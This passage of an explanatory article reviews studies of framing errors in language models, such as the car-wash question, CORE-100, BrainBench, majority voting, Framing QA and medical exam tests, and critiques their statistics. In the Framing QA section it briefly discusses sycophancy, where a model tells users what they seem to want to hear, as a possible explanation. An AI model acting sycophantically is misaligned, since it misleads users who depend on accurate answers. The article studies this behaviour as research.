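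Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through one gateway, soon ran a larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning in a separate field. Opper added no instructions of its own and kept every provider's default settings.

On a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose to walk. Opper then asked each model ten more times:

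| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | GLM-4.7 (6), Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, all Llama and Mistral models |

Five models were always right, 15 were sometimes right and 33 were never right. Ten runs are too few to take "always" and "never" literally. A model that is right 10% of the time will score zero in ten runs about 35% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will be right all ten times just as often. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single run and then wrong ten times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice in the results, scoring 4 under its usual name and 2 with the label "EU". If the second entry is the same model served from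 Europe, the difference is probably chance.

The wrong answers all gave much the same explanation, that walking such a short distance is quicker, saves fuel and is better for the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. In the infertile rabbits example, the model likewise brought up the decisive fact and then didn't use it. Sonar correctly chose driving, but its reasoning was still wrong, because it argued that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

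The forced choice makes scoring easy, but it stops a model from asking where the car is. Wunderlich also doesn't state whether the reasoning field came before or after the choice. If it came after, the model would have been justifying an answer it had already given. Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since the write-up ends by recommending that developers supply models with more context, and Opper sells a product for this. The data are public, though, and anyone can repeat the question.

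Opper also had a survey company, Rapidata, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven of the models scored higher. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, with 7 out of 10, was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5 changed its answer from run to run, while each person answered only once, so the 71.5% could mean that most people are always right and the rest always wrong. This is quite possible, because the people in Studdiford and Lupyan's follow-up tended to repeat their errors on questions about everyday events.

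### Reasoning settings and later models

Default settings may have left extended reasoning off for some of the 53 models. Where Opper tested two versions of a model, the one built for reasoning usually did better. Grok-4-1 scored 8 with reasoning and 0 without it, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 2 while Kimi K2 Instruct scored 0. But Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 0, below Sonar Pro's 4.

Individual users reported better results for some models that had failed Opper's test. With a medium reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both gave one user the right answer, to drive, although neither had answered correctly even once in that test. GPT-5.2 recommended walking even at its high setting, but changed its answer when the user added that the car was at home. These are single replies, so they show that the models can answer correctly but not how often they do.

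Newer models still make the error. Opper later opened a site where visitors put questions to a panel of models, and the car wash question came up repeatedly. Walking got 36 of 49 votes in Opper's undated poll *I want to wash my car* and 28 of 44 in another. Grok 4.3 recommended walking in a third poll. GPT-5.5 also recommended it in a poll of four models, though it started to add that driving would be necessary if the car itself had to be there.

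Correct answers to this question are now harder to interpret. Sonar Pro, which can search the web, chose to take the car in one of the Opper polls and cited the car-wash test in its explanation. The question may also have been in other models' training data, as the birthday paradox was.

New questions of the same kind avoid this problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater. Each request also contains numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out why the request can't be carried out and doesn't give a plan or result that ignores this.

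Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14.4%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong reasoning model had failed and rewrote those it had solved too easily.

In many of the failures, the model had recognised the problem. GLM-5.1 recognised it but went ahead anyway on 44.0% of the requests, and recognised it and refused on only 27.1%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 13.5% and 54.8%. When Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind and asked about the relevant fact without the original request, the models could often supply it, so they mostly knew the facts but didn't use them when the prompt looked like a planning task.

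### The influence of the distance and the goal

Li and colleagues looked for the words in the car-wash question that produce the wrong answer. They used six open-weight models: four sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. With open weights, researchers can read the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word. This gives a score for the prompt x:

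s(x) = log p(walk | x) − log p(drive | x)

A positive score means the model is more likely to choose walking than driving. Qwen3.5-27B scored 2.2, which makes walking about nine times as likely as driving. Qwen3-4B scored 13.8, which makes walking about a million times as likely. All six models were more likely to choose walking in every wording of the question.

The next step was to replace one part of the prompt and leave the rest alone. The part was either the goal of getting the car washed or the statement that the car wash is just 100 metres away (Li and colleagues used 100 metres instead of 50). They made each replacement in three ways, by masking the words, by putting something neutral in their place, or by contradicting them. The change in the score measures the influence of that part, and the two influences give a ratio:

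heuristic dominance ratio = |change in s from replacing the distance| / |change in s from replacing the goal|

For Qwen3-4B, contradicting the distance lowered the score by 30.3, which turned a strong preference for walking into a strong preference for driving. Contradicting the goal changed the score by only 3.5, giving a distance-to-goal ratio of about 8.7. A model that understood the task would have a ratio well below 1, because the car has to be at the car wash at any distance, and only a change of goal would make walking sensible.

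Li and colleagues report ratios from 8.7 to 38.0 across the six models. These figures are correct for contradicted text, but the ratios calculated from the paper's scores are about 1.2 to 19 for the neutral replacement and about 1.3 to 40 for masking.

The ratio varies so much partly because it divides by the change from replacing the goal, which is often close to zero. Contradicting the distance caused the same drop of 30.3 in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B has a ratio of 38 only because its goal effect was 0.8, compared with 3.5 for Qwen3-4B. The ratio also ignores the direction of each change. With the neutral replacement, removing the goal moved all six models further towards walking. Someone with no car to wash can walk, so the goal influenced the models in the right direction, but too weakly.

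A second experiment is easier to interpret. Li and colleagues asked about trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The models should recommend driving to the car wash at every distance, but all six recommended walking for short trips to either place. For the car wash, they switched to driving somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres.

The curves for the two places differed. Qwen3.5-27B's average score was 13.4 lower for the car wash than for the coffee shop, a large shift towards driving. At 10 metres, however, the model still favoured walking to the car wash, with a score of 2.4. Li and colleagues describe the effect of distance as approximately independent of the goal, which fits some of the models better than this one.

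The scores come from the position right after a fixed marker, "Final:", so the models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, wrote no reasoning before answering. The experiments therefore can't show whether a reasoning trace would have changed the answers, or whether the distance affects larger commercial models' answers in the same way.

### When the hidden condition is removed

A model could pass the car-wash test by always choosing the more laborious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs that offer a choice between two actions. In one version of each pair, an unstated condition rules out the convenient action. In the other, a small edit removes that condition, so the convenient action is best. Their earlier set used looser pairs, in which the errand changed from washing the car to picking up a gift card at the car wash.

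In July 2026, they tested ten models on CORE-100, asking each question seven times. The table counts pairs by the model's most common answer to each version:

| Pairs out of 100 | Both versions right | Laborious action both times | Convenient action both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
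| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 39 | 19 |

The last column shows the car-wash error. The strongest models had almost stopped making it, but others still often did when an object had to be in a particular place. On the 16 pairs of this type, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time when the condition applied, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right.

The more common failure was choosing the action that took more work when nothing required it. Some models may have learned that a question of this form usually contains a trap, which would be overfitting to framing in the opposite direction. General caution would produce the same pattern, and the counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

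DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best result here and one of the worst on Wu and colleagues' requests, probably partly because those requests were selected for difficulty. But CORE-100 also includes the right action as one of two choices, whereas Wu and colleagues' prompts are requests for help with something impossible, which the model has to reject without being given that option.

CORE-100 also tests the effect of telling a model the missing condition. Adding a clause that stated the condition raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 91.6% to 97.0% and Llama 4 Scout's from 80.4% to 96.7%. A clause of similar length and structure that didn't state it had almost no effect, which suggests that the information made the difference, not just the extra words. The results support the account of the user who got GPT-5.2 to change its answer by mentioning where the car was.

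### BrainBench and extended thinking

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extends the car-wash idea to 100 questions in 20 categories. In one, your boat is due for repair at a dock 100 metres away, and the model has to choose whether you should walk or sail there. In another, your internet connection is down, and the choice is between looking up help online and phoning the provider. Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models, and ran two of them both with and without extended thinking (Tang's term for a longer reasoning trace).

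*Accuracy* is the share of all responses that were right, and *consistency* is the share of questions that a model got right in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the best accuracy, 80.3%, and a consistency of 74.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3% but a consistency of 58.0%, because it got many questions right in some runs and wrong in others. The category with the boat and the car wash was one of the two hardest, at 40% on average, and GPT-4o got every question in it wrong.

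Extended thinking raised accuracy from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4, but its effect varied by question category. Both models improved on questions about social intentions, by 33 and 27 points. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on simple physics, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a phrase. Tang calls this an overthinking paradox, in which deliberation sometimes replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one.

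The category results rest on too few responses to support this. Tang describes ten runs per question, but also gives a total of 300 responses per model for 100 questions, which is three runs each. The scores fit three runs, since a category of five questions would then have 15 responses, and the reported changes are all multiples of one fifteenth. The 27-point loss on simple physics is therefore a loss of four correct responses, which could come from just two questions. Over the whole set, extended thinking added nine correct responses out of 300 for Opus 4.6 and ten for GPT-5.4.

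On three of the questions, no model ever gave the correct answer. Tang regards these as shared blind spots, but the answer key could also be wrong, and there is no formal human baseline to check it against. People may find some of the questions harder than Tang expects, since more than a quarter of Rapidata's sample chose to walk to the car wash.

### Taking a majority vote

If a model is sometimes right, asking it the same question several times can help. Wang and colleagues introduced a way to do this, called *self-consistency*, in 2023. The method samples several lines of reasoning and selects the most frequent answer (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). It works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

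Suppose that a model is right with probability p on each run, that it gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, and that the runs are independent. In 11 runs, the majority is right if at least 6 answers are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are right.

| Right in a single run | Majority of 11 right |
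|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 99% |

Voting therefore raises the accuracy of a good model and lowers that of a poor one. A user who asks the second model in the table once has a 20% chance of getting the right answer, but a user who takes the majority of 11 answers has almost no chance. The agreement between runs also makes the wrong answer look well supported.

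In Opper's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 4 of 10 runs and GLM-4.7 in 6 of 10. If these were their true rates, majority voting would make GLM-4.7 more accurate and Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate. But a model with a true rate of 60% gets 4 or fewer of ten runs right about 17% of the time, so neither result reliably shows whether the model's true rate is above or below 50%.

Scattered errors are much less of a problem. If a model is right 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 different answers, then in 100 runs we would expect about 20 right answers and about 4 of each wrong one, so the right answer would easily be the most common. Errors could scatter like this on the question about the two games if the model combined the numbers differently each time, but not on the car-wash question, which has only one wrong option.

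### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a question when it always picks the most likely next token. If this answer is wrong, they sample 15 more answers to the same question with some randomness. They call the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

This definition is strict. A model that answers the car-wash question correctly 20% of the time has only a 3.5% chance of being wrong in 15 samples in a row, so its error would nearly always count as inconsistent, even though a majority vote over 11 runs would be wrong about 99% of the time.

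Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error made by nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024, and whether the trend continues in reasoning models is an open question.

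They then tested ways to detect errors without knowing the right answer. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
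| The model's own judgement that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

The poor result in the first row follows from the definition of a self-consistent error. Samples of such an error always agree, while samples of a right answer sometimes differ, so the method can rate the errors as more reliable than the right answers.

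Most science and trivia questions don't imitate a famous puzzle, so many of these repeated errors may come from gaps in knowledge rather than framing.

More recent models also repeat their answers on questions like the car wash. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95.0% of the 400 CORE-100 prompts correctly in all seven samples. Its average accuracy was about 95.2%, so it must have almost always failed the rest. Qwen3-32B was right every time on 77.8% of the prompts and had an average accuracy of about 88%, so it got the rest right nearly half the time. Asking again would often have exposed Qwen's errors but almost never Opus's.

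How often an error repeats also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a 100-metre version of the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs with one set of instructions. When those instructions were part of a longer prompt, it was wrong in all 20 runs. A score such as 0 out of 10 therefore applies only to the model with the prompt that was tested.

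### Bias, variance and longer reasoning

Statisticians have a way to measure how much of an error repeats. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply it to language models by asking the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much individual answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 when the model makes the same error every time and 1 when none of the error is systematic.

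They use several versions of the formula. The one based on squared differences is the easiest to calculate by hand. It assigns each possible answer a 1 if the model chooses it and a 0 if not, then adds up the squared differences between these values and those for the correct answer.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% right, 80% one wrong answer | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
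| 20% right, 20% each of four wrong answers | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 60% right, 40% one wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |

The first two models are equally accurate, but only the first mostly repeats a single mistake when it is wrong. The third makes half as many errors as the first, yet a larger share of its error comes from variance. This share can therefore rise even when a model becomes more accurate.

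Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The share of error due to variance was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short responses to the same science question. The longer responses were less consistent, although accuracy was about the same.

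This result may be compatible with the idea that long reasoning pulls a model back to the same familiar solution. Such a pull should make longer traces produce more bias, not more variance, but the questions in these tests were mostly ordinary ones with no famous version to return to. The average could also hide a minority of questions on which errors become more uniform.

In the comparison of long and short responses, the model determined the length itself, so the longer ones may simply be those in which its reasoning became confused. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget instead, the share of error from variance fell. It also fell when they combined several responses, which averages out variance but leaves bias in place, so a majority vote can't correct a framing error that occurs in most runs.

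Repeating the car-wash question at different budgets wouldn't settle the matter. With only two possible answers, the share from variance always equals the accuracy, as the first and third rows of the table show, so it adds no information. The birthday question would be better because it has many possible wrong answers. If longer reasoning strengthens the pull of the paradox, more of the wrong answers should be 23. If it confuses the model, the wrong answers should be more spread out.

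### Confidence and agreement between models

A model can repeat an answer without being confident in it. The clearest evidence on confidence in the car-wash answer comes from Li and colleagues' scores. All six models always preferred walking, but the odds ranged from about nine to one in Qwen3.5-27B to a million to one in Qwen3-4B. If each model gave its most likely answer, users would see "walk" every time and couldn't detect this difference. Model size was a poor guide to the strength of the preference, since Qwen3-14B favoured walking far more strongly than Qwen3-32B did.

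Asking a model to judge its own answer gives a second measure. In Tan and colleagues' tests, this judgement detected self-consistent errors better than chance, while disagreement between samples did not. It may therefore pick up some uncertainty about an answer the model gives every time. But the scores of 0.53 to 0.75 are too low to rely on, and nobody appears to have run this test on the car-wash question.

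Agreement between different models is a separate matter from agreement among one model's repeated answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. For factual questions like these, a second model from another developer is a useful check.

Asking several models would have been a poor check on the car-wash question, which 33 models from many developers got wrong in all ten runs. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 recommended walking and 12 driving, although the correct answer, driving, was in the summary at the top of the page. Part of this agreement comes from the format, because any two models that get a two-option question wrong must give the same answer. But the models also chose the wrong option far more often than the right one, and they gave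 similar reasons. Developers train their models on much the same kind of text, in which people walk to places 50 metres away, so asking more models may only repeat the same assumption.

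## Question forms that imply an answer

The car-wash question misleads models through an assumption about errands, that people usually walk short distances. Other assumptions come from the form of a question, whatever its subject. If someone asks "Is it X?", X is probably a serious candidate. A multiple-choice question usually has exactly one right option, a maths problem usually has a solution, and a patient in an exam question who seems to have a textbook illness usually has it. These assumptions are normally helpful, but each can lead to a wrong answer even when the question doesn't involve a famous puzzle.

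### Leading questions

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of a leading question by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing the wording of the question about it. In one case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local store has closed, but doesn't know whom to name. The model has to classify the legal issue, and the right category is "courts".

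Kim, Bean and colleagues turned 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics into 54,756 questions with neutral, correctly biased or incorrectly biased wording. A neutral question asks which of the listed categories applies. A correctly biased question names the right category ("Is this a courts question?"), and an incorrectly biased one names a wrong category ("Is this a consumer question?"). Some versions add a premise, such as that the person is dissatisfied with the store.

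With neutral wording, the nine models tested got 55–62% of the multiple-choice questions right. The table shows the results when the question named an option but added no premise.

| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | Names the right option | Names a wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 27.5 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 29.3 | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 47.7 | 33.9 |
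| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 34.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.0 | 6.3 |

A model that ignored the suggestion would have a gap of about zero. The gap shrinks with size in every family, and the suggestion hardly affected Llama 3.1 70B. A small model that agrees with almost any suggestion will score well when the suggestion is right, so the larger models' lower scores in the first column don't mean that they have less knowledge.

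The results for premises are harder to interpret. When a misleading premise accompanied a neutral question, every model scored between 67% and 85%, higher than with no premise. A premise that misled the models should have lowered their scores. The answer key may partly explain this. One yes/no example asks whether the small claim is a courts question "based on" the person's dissatisfaction with the store. The key's answer is "No", although the case is a courts question, so the model apparently has to judge the premise as well as the category.

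Kim, Bean and colleagues also use a strict score, which counts a case only if the model answers every wording of it correctly. On multiple-choice questions, this score ranged from 1.4% for Gemma 3 4B to 35.2% for Phi-4. On yes/no questions, average accuracy was 52–61%, but no model got every wording of even one case right.

That zero looks worse than it is. Each case has at least 54 yes/no wordings, so a model with a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would pass only about 6% of cases. Half of the wordings are negative, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" The expected answer is "No", but a model might reply "Yes" and mean that it is a courts question. The multiple-choice scores are more reliable because answering with a letter avoids this ambiguity. Even so, an average of 52–61% on the yes/no questions is poor, since a model that always answered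 "Yes" would get 50%.

These errors follow the suggestion in the question, unlike the scattered answers that trivial rewording can produce, so they are closer to framing overfitting. They could also be *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. Kim, Bean and colleagues treat the two as separate, but a sycophantic model gives the same answer as one that takes the suggestion as evidence. One way to tell them apart would be to attribute the suggestion to someone the user disagrees with, such as the chain's lawyer. A purely sycophantic model should then stop agreeing with the suggestion.

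None of the nine models was a reasoning model. Kim, Bean and colleagues limited answers to 8 tokens for yes/no questions and 16 for multiple choice, and left step-by-step reasoning and closed models to future work. Step-by-step reasoning might help a model check the suggestion against the facts, or lead it to argue for the suggested option.

### Lists of options

Multiple-choice questions usually have one right answer, and models seem to answer as if this were always so, even when told otherwise. For *SCoRE*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 100,000 questions in Chinese and English from a hand-made database of everyday facts and rules. Some have several correct options. For example, a question might describe fruit on a set of shelves and ask which items could be on the middle one.

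Although the prompt told models that more than one option could be right, they still tended to treat the questions as having a single answer, and sometimes stopped as soon as they had found one correct option. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this happens because single-answer questions are very common in training data. Gema and colleagues explain the birthday question in a similar way. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

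Zhan and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or whether reasoning models did it more than others. The thirteen models they tested included several reasoning models, such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, and several others, such as GPT-4o. A useful measure would be the share of questions with two or more correct options on which a model chose exactly one. Researchers would also need to check whether the model had found the other correct options before leaving them out, because failing to find them is an ordinary reasoning error.

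A list of options also implies that at least one is right. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers". In their example, the original answer was "Reassurance", meaning that the patient needed no treatment. A clinician then reviewed the questions and kept the 68 where the new option was correct.

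| Right answers out of 68 | Original | Correct option replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63 | 57 | −6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | −11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | −18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | −23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | −26 |

All six models did worse, but the two reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. This is the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found for most of their pairs on ReasoningTrap. The other four models were also told to reason step by step, but their performance still fell further. The comparison didn't include R1 or o3-mini with reasoning mode off, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

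The article's text assigns three of the drops to the wrong models, though the table is consistent. The confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions, not 68. Neither problem affects the large drops, but R1's drop of six questions is small enough to treat with caution.

Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. Someone who half remembers the topic can recognise "Reassurance" as the best option in the original, but in the altered version they have to be confident enough to reject every specific option, which takes more knowledge. Medical exams also tend to ask for the best answer, and removing it leaves a second-best one that may still be defensible. The clinician rejected 32 questions, which suggests that this problem was common. Bedi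 and colleagues didn't test doctors, who would probably also do somewhat worse on the altered questions.

Asking the same questions without a list of answers would help to separate these explanations. If a model recommends reassurance when given no answer options but chooses an unnecessary drug from a list that omits reassurance, the list caused the error. If it recommends the drug both times, it probably lacks the knowledge that the drug is unnecessary.

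In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings on a large collection of medical tests. More reasoning improved results on almost every test. One of the two exceptions was a Med-HALT test in which the model has to recognise that none of the options is right. Reasoning models may therefore be better at this than other models, as Bedi and colleagues' results suggest, but may not improve further when they reason for longer.

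### Problems that imply a solution

Many of RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems were altered versions of familiar ones. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) used 150 prompts, most of which don't resemble any particular puzzle. DNR stands for "Don't Reason", because each prompt needs only a short reply.

One maths problem describes a recipe with 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the rest is split equally between frosting and glaze, "but the frosting uses 70 mL". The task is to work out how much goes into the glaze. After the batter, 80 mL remains, so an equal split would give the frosting 40 mL, not 70. The right response is to point out this contradiction. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 identified it early, then generated more than 29,000 tokens trying to make the numbers fit.

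In another prompt, a child sets up a concert stall. The prompt gives the stall's distance from a road in blocks and the music's tempo in beats per minute, both as short calculations, then asks what colour the stage curtains were. A smaller distilled model tried to work out the colour from the numbers and repeated one passage of this reasoning 120 times. GPT-4o replied in about 300 tokens that the prompt didn't give the colour. The numbers were also a distraction, but they could seem relevant only to a model that treated the question as answerable.

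Bamgbose and colleagues ran each model with and without instructions that explained how to handle such prompts. These are the scores for two of the five categories:

| Correct within 1,000 tokens (%) | Unanswerable, no instructions | Unanswerable, instructions | Maths, no instructions | Maths, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 98 | 16 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 12 | 82 | 0 | 4 |
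| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 76 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The limit of 1,000 tokens includes the reasoning, so a model that needed 2,000 tokens to reach the right answer scored the same as one that got it wrong. The zeros therefore don't show that reasoning models never detect the problem. With instructions and no token limit, R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average across the five categories. The table is better evidence that reasoning models use more tokens than they need than that they reach wrong answers.

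Reasoning models also did badly in a separate comparison that varied how much they reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged more than 2,000 tokens, got 22% of the unanswerable questions right. The larger gpt-oss model got 14% at its low setting, 16% at medium and 12% at high. With 50 questions, the differences between settings amount to one or two answers. The low scores at every setting suggest that the model treated the questions as answerable from the start, rather than reaching that conclusion through its reasoning.

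The choice of prompts also favours GPT-4o in the comparison. Bamgbose and colleagues looked for prompts on which advanced models wrote far more than a non-reasoning baseline, then had GPT-4o write more of the same kind. This selects questions that are unusually troublesome for reasoning models. Colleagues who answered a sample of the prompts also made mistakes, getting 82% right and scoring lowest in maths.

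The DNR Bench scores and Bedi and colleagues' results together suggest that reasoning helps more when the question's form allows for refusal. Bedi and colleagues' questions include "None of the other answers" as an option, so a model that checks each option in turn will eventually reach it. The milk problem offers no such option, so the model has to decide for itself that the question is faulty. CORE-100 and Wu and colleagues' impossible requests differed in the same way.

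### Routine clinical cases

In medical exam questions, a few typical details often point to a diagnosis, and the diagnosis points to a treatment. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions that start this way but include a fact that rules out the usual answer.

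The paper's introductory example describes a patient taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting. In exam questions, patients on this drug often turn out to have a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. Asked about a patient with no brain, GPT-4o still took an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as a sign of a possible bleed.

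Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. The routine response to a doubtful reading is to measure again, and o1 recommended doing so on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. DeepSeek R1 made a similar error, and its trace also includes the false claim that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead. As with the "temporarily" infertile rabbits, the models invented a fact that made the usual answer possible.

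In 53 of the questions, one option is to gather more information before acting. Some of these questions describe a test result close to the level at which doctors normally intervene and include a reason why that level doesn't apply to this patient.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek R1 at 52%, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 50%, and o1 at 48%. R1 is the reasoning counterpart of V3, so training for reasoning barely changed the score here. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

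The comparison with people is less one-sided than the averages suggest. R1 averaged 51% on the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong, which implies about 52% on the other 80. The questions that were hard for physicians were thus about as hard for R1 as the rest. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues note that on some of the 20, the model followed the stated facts while most of the physicians didn't.

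Five physicians are also a small group, and only one was a neurologist, though some of the questions were about neurology. They had two hours for 100 questions, or a little over a minute per question.

A more basic limitation is that mARC-QA has no matched pairs. Without the same question about a patient who does have a brain, we can't tell how many errors came from the familiar pattern and how many from gaps in knowledge. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues tried to rule out knowledge gaps by including only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate. They acknowledge that this review doesn't establish that the questions measure rigid thinking.

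*MedEinst* (2026) comes closer to a matched-pair test because it alters diagnostic cases so that the usual shortcut gives the wrong diagnosis. Leading models had high accuracy on the original cases but were still very susceptible to the shortcut. This result makes it more likely that pattern matching caused at least some of the errors on mARC-QA.

### Newer models on the medical tests

Warner and colleagues reran mARC-QA in a study of 61 models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The average score was 36.8%, lower than the best models scored in the original study. Many of the 61 were small open-weight models, which pull the average down, so the lower score doesn't mean that models have got worse. The average is also little evidence of how the strongest models now compare with the physicians.

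Warner and colleagues also found that Grok 4's score on mARC-QA varied by 11 percentage points between runs when they shuffled the options, compared with 2 points when the order stayed the same. The order has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, so a comparison between models on this test should average over several orders. Otherwise, a lead of five or ten points might disappear when the order changes.

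For comparison, newer models were tested on ordinary exam questions in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. These scores leave little doubt about the models' textbook knowledge, but in most licensing questions the presentation is typical and the usual answer is correct. A model could therefore score this well and still give the usual answer when a detail makes it wrong.

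No one appears to have repeated Bedi and colleagues' test on the leading models of 2026, or published scores for those models on DNR Bench. The Framing QA results are recent, but they come from older, fairly small models. The size of each effect in the best current reasoning models is therefore unknown.

### What exam questions can't show about practice

The medical studies show that models make errors of this kind outside riddles and famous paradoxes too. The models usually know the professional subject matter well, but their scores drop after a change that shouldn't confuse an expert. However, some of the errors may come from the conventions of written medical exams rather than from medicine itself.

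The replaced-answer test is the clearest example. Doctors don't normally choose from four printed options, so a model that wrongly trusts such a list might give better advice without one. But exam questions are easier than practice in some ways. The writer has already selected the facts that matter, including the one that rules out the usual answer, and put them in a short paragraph. In a hospital, that fact might be on page 40 of the patient's record, or nobody might have asked about it yet.

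The scores also don't measure how often the error would occur with real patients, because mARC-QA consists entirely of exceptions. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients who appear to be routine cases has an unusual feature that changes the right decision. A model that gets half of these unusual cases wrong and all the others right would be wrong for 1 patient in 200. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are, whether a doctor would catch them, and how often doctors make the same mistakes. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues acknowledge that real patients are unlikely to resemble those in their questions.

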